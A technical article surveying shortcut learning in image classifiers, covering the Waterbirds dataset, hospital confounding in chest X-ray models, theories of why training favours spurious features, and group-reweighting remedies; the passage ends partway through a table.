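# Shortcut learning when the shortcut is unknown

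## What a shortcut is and in what ways it can be unknown

Shortcut learning is a machine-learning model's tendency to solve a task using a feature that merely accompanies the right answer in the training data, instead of the feature its designers intended. Much of the research concerns classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs such as photographs into categories. If nearly all the cows in the examples stand on grass, a classifier can do well by detecting grass. It will keep doing well on ordinary photographs of cows but fail on a cow on a beach.

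*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder test conditions. Later work builds on this definition. A decision rule is any mapping from inputs to categories. Many such rules do not fit the training data, and some fit it but fail on new examples from the same source. Shortcuts work on both but fail when conditions change, whereas the intended solution continues to work.

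In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these images: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and position. People go by shape, but the network went by position and did no better than guessing once the researchers moved the objects around.

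In this example, shape is the core feature, the one the classifier is meant to use. Position is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, and it is known when someone can name that feature and measure or edit it. Moving the objects produced a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls features spurious because they tend to change when the distribution shifts.

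Which feature is core depends on the task and can't be determined from the images alone. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates this with photographs of birds. The background is spurious if the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their appearance, but if the task is to classify the same birds by habitat, the background becomes the core feature and the bird becomes spurious. A person therefore has to specify which features are core, and much of the difficulty with unknown shortcuts comes from this requirement.

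### The Waterbirds data

The bird example has a standard dataset, Waterbirds. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) built it by cutting birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show ocean or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class are on the matching background and 5% are on the other.

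The label and the background together define four groups. A group consists of all examples with the same label and the same value of the spurious feature. A group label is an annotation of which group an example belongs to.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Papers disagree about which count belongs to which group. The table follows Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset and state that its smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land. *ExMap* (2024) gives the same four counts, which add up to the 4,795 training images that Sagawa and colleagues report. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) swaps the counts for landbirds and waterbirds, which would make the smallest group 56 landbirds on water. The percentages fit both versions,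 since each gives a 95/5 split for each kind of bird.

The simplest shortcut is to label every bird on land a landbird and every bird on water a waterbird. This rule is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 images, or 95.0% of the training set, without using any information about the bird itself. It is wrong on the remaining 240, which are the minority examples, the training examples on which the spurious feature points to the wrong label.

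Ordinary training gives a classifier little reason to avoid such a rule. Its name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it looks for the settings θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here x is an image, y its label, and the loss ℓ a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The background appears nowhere in the formula except as part of x. Every image has the same weight, so the 240 minority examples together have a twentieth of it. (Why training so often prefers the background to the bird, when both would lower the loss, is a further question.)

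Average accuracy hides the same problem, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any group. The background rule scores 95% on average and 0% on its worst group.

### Why an ordinary test does not expose the rule

People usually test a classifier on a random part of the data that they set aside before training. A random split preserves the association between bird and background in the test set. Out of 1,000 test images from the same source, about 950 will again show a bird on its matching background, so the background rule will again be right on about 950. A classifier that goes by the bird and misidentifies one in twenty gets the same score, so the score does not show whether a classifier relies on the bird or the background.

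Looking for a small dip in average accuracy doesn't help much either. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of 4,795 images, so a classifier that went from getting all of them wrong to getting all of them right would raise its average by only about 1.2 points.

Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem by building a test set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so the background rule would score 50%. They note that they could do this only because they were making the pictures themselves. To compute average accuracy, they weighted each group by its share of the training data, so their averages are roughly what an ordinary test would have reported. A standard image network had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% after ordinary training. When they stopped the training early, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%, close to what the background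 rule alone would give.

In another of their comparisons, with settings tuned for the worst group, ordinary training reached 97.0% accuracy on average and 63.7% on the worst group, while a training method that directly targets the worst group reached 93.5% and 91.4%. An engineer with only an ordinary test set would have chosen the first classifier, which relies on the background, because its average accuracy was 3.5 points higher.

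Worst-group accuracy exposes the problem, but computing it requires groups, and forming them requires first identifying the background as the attribute to group by. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the spurious attribute as "typically unknown" in its formal account of ordinary training. When the attribute is unknown, worst-group accuracy cannot be used to reveal the shortcut.

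### Chest X-rays that reveal the hospital

Waterbirds is artificial, and its makers knew the shortcut because they had put it there. The best-known medical case came from real data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in images from Mount Sinai (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%), so the hospital system was a strong clue to whether an image showed pneumonia.

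AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai data, a rule that ignores the image and ranks patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861. A neural network trained on the pooled data reached 0.931 on new patients from the same two systems, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within NIH, and 0.815 in Indiana. The pooled score was higher than the score at either hospital because telling the hospitals apart helped so much in ranking the pooled patients.

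Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. This does not prove that the pneumonia model relied on the hospital, so they ran a more informative experiment in which they controlled the association between hospital and pneumonia. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates per hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the model scored 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The rise at the original hospitals is well supported, and it clearly did not carry over to Indiana, though the fall there is less certain because the Indiana data included only 39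 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

The researchers in this case say they cannot fully determine which factors mattered. Papers that retell it often attribute it to the metal tokens that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, which differ between hospitals and were influential. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 35.7 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Scanner, image processing and file compression may all leave traces.

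They also warn that a model relying on a shortcut could pass even a test at a new hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and the tube shows on the X-ray. A model that detects tubes could score well at every hospital where the images come from patients already under treatment, then miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient in the emergency department. It is therefore better to define a shortcut by the feature it relies on, as *Navigating Shortcuts* does, than to wait for a benchmark on which the model fails.

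### Overfitting, label errors and backdoors

Other faults produce similar symptoms, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Overfitting means that a model has fitted accidents of particular training examples. A network that recognises each training photograph by a chance speckle of pixels will fail on new photographs of landbirds on land from the same source, because they lack those speckles, whereas a network that relies on the background will classify them correctly. New data from the same source can therefore distinguish overfitting from a shortcut. Zech and colleagues used this argument to rule out plain overfitting, since all their scores came from patients the model had not trained on. The two faults can occur together, though. The Waterbirds network with 60.0% worst-group accuracy had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. *An Investigation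 of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes this as memorising the minority examples while relying on the spurious feature for the rest.

With a label error, the annotation is wrong. If an annotator marks a sparrow in a forest as a waterbird, the label conflicts with the background, just as it does for a correctly labelled minority example such as a mallard in a forest. Someone who knows birds can tell the two cases apart by looking at the pictures. Correcting the sparrow's label removes the conflict, while the mallard remains a waterbird on land. Label errors can also have the opposite effect on test scores. A shortcut typically inflates the score on data from the model's own hospital, but Zech and colleagues remark that a model trained on noisy labels might do worse on that data than on outside images that a physician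 had carefully selected and labelled. Labelling practice can also help to create a shortcut. Their software marked a Mount Sinai patient as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, and they suspect that this accounts for part of the difference in rates between the hospitals.

A backdoor differs from other shortcuts in that an attacker chooses the feature and controls when it appears. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes the usual method, in which the attacker adds a few images with a visual trigger, such as a coloured patch, to the training data and gives them whatever label the attack requires. The model then behaves normally until the trigger appears. A suspected patch can be tested by pasting it onto a photo of a mallard on a lake and checking whether the model's answer changes to "landbird". The background shortcut requires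 no tampering, since a mallard on a lawn is enough to trigger it. The survey acknowledges that the patch is formally a spurious feature like any other, and methods against backdoors may help with other shortcuts, and vice versa.

### Ways of not knowing the shortcut

"Unknown" covers several situations in this literature, and they differ in what a developer would have to find out.

In the mildest case, someone suspects the feature but has no annotations for it. A developer may be fairly sure that backgrounds are a problem but have only photographs labelled "waterbird" or "landbird", with no record of the background in each image and hence no group labels. The worst-group method of Sagawa and colleagues can't be used without these labels, because it takes the group of every training example as an input. Their Waterbirds set has 4,795 images to annotate, but a set of celebrity faces they also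 used, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature, has 162,770. *Just Train Twice* (2021) is one of the methods that try to train without these annotations.

The problem is harder when nobody suspects the feature, even if the training data contain minority examples. The X-ray study describes a possible example at Mount Sinai. A network could tell portable scans taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Only after going through images by hand did the researchers notice that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that one kind of scan was stored with its colours inverted. They did not show that the pneumonia model used this difference, only that it could have. The training data contained many counterexamples to the shortcut,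 since most patients on the wards did not have pneumonia, but no one knows how to sort the examples without knowing the feature.

That evidence disappears when the feature is unsuspected and the correlation is complete, meaning that the training data contain no minority examples. In one such version of Waterbirds, which *AIM* (2025) describes as the most extreme challenge, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. A rule based on the background and a rule based on the bird then agree on every training image, and on every test image from the same source. Annotating the backgrounds would not help to separate the two rules, because the background annotations would match the bird labels exactly. In the versions of the dataset that Kirichenko and colleagues generated, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% with the usual 5% of minority examples and 38.4% with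 none.

The definition in Ye and colleagues excludes complete correlations, because it requires a spurious attribute to occur with more than one label in the training data. *Navigating Shortcuts* objects that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious, and this seems right. The background is not part of what makes a bird a waterbird, even if the training data has no photos of ducks on lawns. A developer who knows about the background shortcut at least knows to look for such photos, but one who doesn't has no reason to look for them rather than any others.

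A shortcut can also be a feature that people cannot perceive. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of high-frequency patterns, fine variation from pixel to pixel that networks use even though it is almost invisible to the human eye. The traces that a particular camera leaves in its images may be another example. A person cannot tell by looking which value of such a feature an image has. This makes the usual advice to "look at the data" rather weak, since an annotator could study all 4,795 pictures and be unable to label any of them. Sometimes a separate record supplies the value, such as a file that lists which scanner took which X-ray, but somebody has to think of consulting it.

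Geirhos and colleagues tell an anecdote about rats that shows how this can mislead careful people. The rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The experimenters were looking for a visual cue, but the rats were smelling the paint. This problem is familiar, though the story itself rests on a personal communication and is only an illustration.

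Whether people can perceive a feature is independent of whether the training data contain minority examples, in which the feature and the label disagree. A camera may leave an invisible trace that matches the label in every training image, or in only 95% of them. In the second case, the other 5% are minority examples, even though no one could pick them out by eye.

Finally, a developer may know one shortcut while the data contain several. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives an example in which, besides the familiar backgrounds, the waterbird pictures bear a photographer's signature and the landbird pictures do not. A developer who knows about backgrounds can collect birds of both kinds on both backgrounds and report good accuracy in all four groups, while the classifier may be relying on the signature. The developer does not know whether the list of known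 shortcuts is complete, and may lack other information about any shortcut missing from it. A remedy's coverage is the set of shortcuts it acts on, out of all those in the data, and in this example it is one out of two. For the X-rays, nobody knows the total number of shortcuts. A hospital could mask the metal token in every image, but those 49 regions suggest that a network would still have many other ways to tell where the image came from.

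## Why training settles on the shortcut

Two separate causes push training towards a shortcut. The first is statistical. If the core feature doesn't perfectly predict the label, the spurious feature adds information, and the best possible predictor on the training data uses it. The second is geometric, and it operates even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. Many rules then fit the training data, and gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce the loss, tends towards one that relies on the spurious feature. A better training procedure might fix the geometric problem, but it can't fix the statistical one, because in that case using the shortcut gives the lowest loss.

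### When the core feature is imperfect

Suppose a label y is +1 or −1, equally often. A core cue c agrees with it 75% of the time, a spurious cue s agrees with it 85% of the time, and for a given label the two cues err independently. By Bayes' rule, the odds from such cues multiply, so their logarithms add:

$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1\mid c,s)}{P(y=-1\mid c,s)} = c\,\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} + s\,\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.10\,c + 1.73\,s$$

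If the core cue is +1 and the spurious cue is −1, the sum is 1.10 − 1.73 = −0.63, so the best guess is −1, which is right about 65% of the time. The best predictor therefore follows the spurious cue whenever the two conflict, and the core cue changes only its confidence. Its accuracy is 85%, the same as if it used the spurious cue alone. If the spurious cue later agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the predictor's accuracy drops to 10%, while a classifier that used only the core cue would stay at 75%.

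Coloured MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which the task is to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape alone can give at most 75% accuracy. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other (85% overall if the parts are equal in size), but in only 10% of the test data. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) trained a network on this data in the ordinary way, and it scored 91.1% on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. With greyscale images, it scored 73.0% on the test. The 91.1% training score is higher than colour and shape together can explain, so the network must also have memorised some images.

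A spurious cue can cause errors even when it is weaker than the core cue. A spurious cue that agrees with the label 60% of the time has a weight of about 0.41, which is too small to outweigh a clear view of a bird but may be enough to decide the answer when the bird is blurred. The core cue's weight rises with its reliability, reaching 4.60 at 99% agreement and growing without limit as agreement approaches 100%. At 100%, the spurious cue adds no information, and the statistical explanation for relying on it no longer applies.

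### When the core feature is perfect

The bird determines the label on Waterbirds, yet networks trained on it still use the background. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trace this to the usual loss for classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score f(x), whose sign is its answer. The margin of an example is m = y·f(x), which is positive if the answer is right. The cross-entropy loss is

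$$\ell = \ln(1+e^{-m})$$

This loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights even after every answer is right, and the examples with the smallest margins increasingly dominate the updates. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, if a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent tends towards the maximum-margin separator, the boundary farthest from its nearest examples. Its weights point in the same direction as the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

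Suppose a core feature has size 1, a spurious feature has size 3, and the two are perfectly correlated in training, so positive examples are at (1, 3) and negative ones at (−1, −3). The smallest weights that satisfy w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 are (0.1, 0.3). Gradient descent from zero moves in this direction from the first step, because every example pushes the weights along (1, 3). If the spurious feature of a positive example is then flipped, the example is at (1, −3) and its score is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The model misclassifies it, even though its core feature is unchanged and matched the label in every training example.

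The spurious feature gets three times the weight of the core feature, and the classifier multiplies that weight by a value three times as large, so the spurious feature contributes nine times as much to the output. Using the core feature alone would require weights of (1, 0), which have length 1, compared with about 0.32 for (0.1, 0.3).

### Why a few minority examples don't prevent it

Adding a minority example to this toy case, such as a positive example at (1, −3), adds the condition w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are (1, 0), so the maximum-margin separator ignores the spurious feature, however rare the minority examples are. Yet the 240 minority examples in Waterbirds do not have this effect. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) started from this puzzle in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* and found two reasons,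 which they call skews. They studied both on deliberately easy tasks, with a core feature that predicts the label perfectly and a spurious feature with only two values.

The geometric skew arises because real core features vary. Some waterbirds are harder to recognise than others, and Nagarajan and colleagues observed on standard image sets that separating more examples by core features alone takes larger weights. (They take this as a fact and don't explain it.) The few minority examples therefore need only small core weights. The cheapest way to fit everything is to let the spurious feature handle the majority and add just enough core weight to rescue the minority. If r is the size of the core weights that the minority needs, divided by the size that the whole training set needs, the weight on a spurious feature of size 1 satisfies

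$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_{\text{sp}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1$$

With r = 0.04, the spurious weight is at least 0.6. Flipping the spurious feature then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, enough to turn a margin of 1 into an error. With r = 1, the spurious weight must be zero. One experiment added a spurious number to each handwritten digit. As that number's correlation with the label in the training data rose from none to complete, the maximum-margin classifier did steadily worse on test data where the correlation was reversed.

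They also found a case that is hard to catch by tabulating correlations. They tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and a few green, with no relation between tint and label. On an all-green test set, the network lost at least 20 points of accuracy. They attribute the loss to a hidden association between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels, which no one would see by looking at the pictures.

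The other skew, which they call statistical, concerns how long training takes and doesn't depend on the core feature being imperfect. In the toy case with 95% of examples in the majority, the first step of gradient descent moves the weights along the average of all the examples, (1, 2.7), because 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.7. Later steps have to undo this, but by then the loss is small and so are the updates. The spurious part of the score shrinks relative to the core part only as 1/ln t, where t is training time, so halving it requires squaring the time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues took a balanced set of images and duplicated the majority examples until they outnumbered the minority by ten to one. Duplicates don't change the maximum-margin separator, yet the networks relied more on the spurious feature.

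Puli and colleagues added noise, features that vary between examples but are unrelated to the label. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 features: a core feature of size 1 that always matched the label, a spurious feature of size 10 that matched it 90% of the time, and 298 noise features. The classifier got every training example right. On test data with the correlation reversed, its accuracy was below 40%, and it was still below chance after 50,000 passes over the training data. On new examples, its accuracy was about 90% when the spurious feature matched the label and about 30% when it didn't.

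The classifier had memorised the minority examples in the training set by their noise. Weights that match the noise of one such example raise its margin by an amount that grows with the number of noise features, roughly 300 here, but change any other example's margin by only about the square root of that number, roughly 17. Memorising the exceptions is therefore easier than giving up the shortcut. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens when the minority is small enough and the spurious feature large enough. Their classifier had fewer weights than training examples, so the excess capacity that other researchers had blamed is not necessary for this to happen.

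Their remedy is a loss that rises again once a margin is too large. A classifier that uses the shortcut gives the majority larger margins, whereas one that uses only a perfect core feature can give every example the same margin. They tried four versions of this loss. With settings tuned on group labels, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5% on Waterbirds, and from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9% on a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic group. These are averages over two runs, but they support the view that the loss is part of the cause. The remedy does need minority examples, though. In the completely correlated toy case, the weights (0.1, 0.3) and (1, 0) both give every example a margin of 1, so a preference for equal margins doesn't favour either.

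### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Training a linear classifier can only favor one straight boundary over another, but neural networks can also learn curved boundaries. An influential explanation of their shortcuts is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules. People had long cited this tendency to explain why networks do well on new data, but *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed how much harm it could do.

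"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to classify the examples as well as that feature allows. A feature needs one piece if a single threshold separates the classes, and four if the classes alternate in five bands. The synthetic data had one threshold feature and 49 banded features, each of which could predict the label perfectly by itself. To find out which features a network used, the researchers shuffled their values among the examples. Shuffling the threshold feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 banded features at once changed neither its accuracy nor its confidence. The networks could learn the bands, since they reached 100% accuracy with them when the threshold feature was removed.

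An image version gave the same result. Each picture had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four kinds of image network relied entirely on the digit, although one of them scored 95.4% when given only the photographs.

In both experiments the simple feature predicted the label perfectly, so no example contradicted it. In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues made the threshold feature noisy, so that it could give only 95% accuracy, and left the banded features perfect. The networks still relied on the threshold feature alone and scored 94.0% to 94.9% on ordinary test data, even after a search over the training settings. Simplicity bias therefore hurt performance without any distribution shift. The statistical cause can't explain this result, because the log-odds calculation would have given all the weight to the perfect features.

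Gradient starvation is one explanation for why the other features never catch up. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones, and Pezeshki and colleagues later developed a general theory. Under cross-entropy, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the example's margin. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once the background has given a picture of a mallard on a lake a margin of 5, the network learns almost nothing more from that picture, including about the mallard's shape.

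Their theory treats a very wide network as a linear function of its weights and divides what it can learn into independent directions, which they call features. A feature's strength is how much the network's outputs change when the weights move a given distance in that direction. One feature starves another if increasing its strength reduces the network's final response to the other. They prove that when two features are weakly coupled, the stronger one starves the weaker. These features are mathematical directions and may not correspond to recognizable things such as "background" and "bird".

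One experiment illustrated the effect with two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Neither longer training nor several standard methods for preventing overfitting restored the curved boundary.

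Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs. On Coloured MNIST it raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, the network trained with the penalty still followed colour as much as the ordinary one did, so it had learned shape in addition to colour. The penalty also lowered training accuracy to 70.0%, well below what the colour rule achieves. It works here by moving the network away from the best solution to the training problem. The researchers acknowledge that they chose its settings with access to the test data.

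On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces labelled by hair colour, they reported that the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%. Much of that gain probably reflects a poorly tuned baseline. Puli and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay of ordinary training on the same task and got 72.8% without the penalty and 81.4% with it, a gain of about 9 points instead of 43.

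### Where the explanations conflict

Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only the start of training and doesn't explain why a more predictive feature fails to take over later. Gradient starvation offers one explanation, but they also object that a key assumption of Pezeshki and colleagues' theory of it fails in the linear example with 300 features, where penalising the outputs works anyway. Equal margins explain why the penalty works there, and for linear classifiers they seem to explain it better than gradient starvation does.

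These papers also seem to disagree about the role of margin. Nagarajan and colleagues and Puli and colleagues blame the pursuit of a large margin, whereas Shah and colleagues found that networks settle for a small one. In their experiments, a boundary that used all 50 features would have been much further from the examples than the one the networks learned. The results conflict partly because "margin" refers to different things. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that theorems about large margins in neural networks concern distances in the network's internal representation, where a boundary can be far from the examples even if a tiny change to the picture crosses it. The proof in Shah and colleagues also uses a different loss and covers only a small number of training steps, whereas the maximum-margin results describe the limit of endless training. None of these papers offers a theory that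 covers both sets of results.

Whether longer training helps depends on which explanation is right. It helps, though very slowly, if the problem is slow convergence, but if the maximum-margin separator itself uses the spurious feature, longer training only brings the classifier closer to that separator. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains every failure, and that it is an open question whether one remedy can address them all.

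### Does the simpler feature win?

A popular summary of this research, that the simpler feature wins, needs several qualifications, starting with what "simpler" means. In the toy case with sizes 1 and 3, both features need only one straight boundary, so they are equally simple by Shah and colleagues' definition. The larger one dominates because it is stronger, in roughly Pezeshki and colleagues' sense. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial data because the field had no general definition of a feature. Someone with an unfamiliar dataset therefore can't simply rank its features by simplicity.

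Ease of extraction, meaning how easily a particular network can extract a feature, is a better guide. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) measured it by prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before its answer for an image stops changing. They measured the average depth for several sets of pictures, then stacked pictures from two sets. The lower half was the core feature, and the upper half was a spurious feature perfectly correlated with the label. After training, they tested the network with the upper half blanked out, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

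| Core half (depth) | Accuracy after training with a harder spurious half (depth) | Accuracy after training with an easier spurious half (depth) |
|---|---|---|
| Coats and dresses (3.9) | 98.95% (aircraft and cars, 6.8) | 50.75% (digits, 2.2) |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.30% (aircraft and cars, 6.8) | 50.48% (digits, 2.2) |
| Digits (2.2) | 99.5% (aircraft and cars, 6.8) | 68.78% (characters with a white patch, 1.1) |

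The network took the shortcut only when the spurious half was easier, even though the correlation was complete in every case. The researchers had measured depth on each set separately, so the difference in difficulty predicted this result and was not inferred from it. The prediction was less reliable when the halves were close in difficulty, where the 68.78% figure has a spread of 20 points over four runs.

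How easily a feature is learned also depends on the network. Murali and colleagues describe a white patch whose position reveals whether a digit is odd or even. A network that processes each piece of the image separately and then pools the results can't use the position, but one that is sensitive to location learns it and fails when the patch moves. So knowing that a feature is in the data isn't enough to predict whether it will become a shortcut.

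A pattern also doesn't have to look simple to a person for a network to learn it. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few images of one class in training sets of at least 50,000 images. They then measured how often adding the pattern to a test image noticeably raised the predicted probability of that class. One to three altered training images were enough to produce a clear effect. Random noise spread over the whole image generally had a stronger effect than a small, tidy mark in the corner. Accuracy on unaltered test images hardly changed, so the networks had learned the pattern in addition to the core features, and an ordinary test would have missed it.

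Training data can also keep a network from relying on the easier feature. *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions* (Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) used coloured digits in which each digit had its own colour 80% of the time. The remaining digits had entirely new colours in one training set and the usual colours of other digits in the other. On a test in which every digit had another digit's colour, networks scored 38.72% after training on new colours and 97.56% after training on swapped ones. Colour was equally easy to extract in both training sets, and both had the same proportion of exceptions. But only the digits with swapped colours were minority examples in the strict sense, because their colours pointed to the wrong label. A 3 in the usual colour of a 7, for example, is evidence against relying on colour. On ordinary test data, the network that relied on colour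 did slightly better, at 99.60% against 98.67%.

A bias toward what is easy to learn can do harm even when there is no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that accuracy can differ between groups of examples, even in balanced data, if one group is harder for the model than another. Unequal accuracy across groups therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned a shortcut.

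### Which layers are responsible, and what pretraining changes

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, investigated where in a network shortcut learning happens. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and small photographs with a digit as a watermark. For each dataset, they made clean data, in which the spurious feature is unrelated to the label, and skewed data, in which they replaced up to 127 of every 128 images with ones where the feature matches the label. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained hybrids, in which some blocks learned from clean data while the rest learned from skewed data.

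Tsoy and Konstantinov measure encoding as the share of the extra error that disappears when the early blocks learn from clean data and the later blocks from skewed data. They measure forgetting as the share that remains when the early blocks learn from skewed data and the later blocks from clean data. They conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the spurious feature, that deep layers mostly forget the core feature, and that no single block is responsible for the whole effect.

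With the strongest skew, the final layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting. That is, training only that layer on clean data, which is itself a remedy, removed most of the extra error, so the earlier layers must have kept much of the information about the core feature. The networks encoded the shortcut almost entirely before the final layer, but not always early. They encoded the watermark in the early or middle blocks, depending on the network, whereas on CelebA about 60% of the encoding of gender happened in the fifth block of six. Choosing which layers to target would thus require some knowledge of the shortcut, and Tsoy and Konstantinov recommend choosing such remedies separately for each dataset and type of network.

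These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but pretraining didn't reliably protect them against shortcuts. On clean Waterbirds test images, the strongest skew raised the error rate from 2.0% to 19.9% for a small vision transformer and from 0.8% to 10.9% for ConvNeXt-T, a more modern convolutional network. ConvNeXt-T had the lowest error on Waterbirds and on the watermarked photographs, but on CelebA the skew raised its error from 5.8% to 20.8%, about as high as for the other three networks.

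All four are small networks by the standards of 2026, so their results may not hold for large vision or language models. Broader pretraining might make a core feature easier to extract, which Murali and colleagues' evidence suggests would make a shortcut less likely. It could equally make a spurious feature easier to extract, and if that feature correlates perfectly with the label in the new training data, those data contain no examples that would correct the model's reliance on it.

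## What each standard remedy must be told about the shortcut

The standard remedies change the training data, or the quantity that training minimises, so that relying on the spurious feature no longer lowers the loss. Most of their formulas contain a term that a developer can fill in only by knowing something about the shortcut, such as which group each example belongs to or which part of an image is irrelevant. In the formulas below, x is an input, y its label, θ the network's settings and ℓ the loss on one example.

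### Reweighting the groups

The simplest remedy multiplies the loss on each training example by a weight α:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{n}{G\,n_{g(i)}}$$

Here n is the number of training examples, G the number of groups, g(i) the group of example i, and n_{g(i)} the size of that group. Every group then has the same total weight, n/G. The term g(i) depends on the shortcut. On Waterbirds, it combines the kind of bird with the background, so somebody must already have identified the background as the attribute to balance.

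With four groups and 4,795 images, each group gets a total weight of about 1,199. Each of the 56 waterbirds on land therefore has a weight of about 21.4, and each of the 3,498 landbirds on land has a weight of about 0.34. Waterbirds now make up half the weight on each background, so the background no longer predicts whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird.

Suppose a developer doesn't suspect the background and balances the data by camera instead. Two cameras took the pictures, and each took half of the images in every original group, so the camera is unrelated to both bird type and background. The four new groups are the combinations of bird type and camera.

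| | Images | Weight per image, balanced by background | Weight per image, balanced by camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.52 | 0.65 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.41 | 2.15 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.13 | 2.15 |

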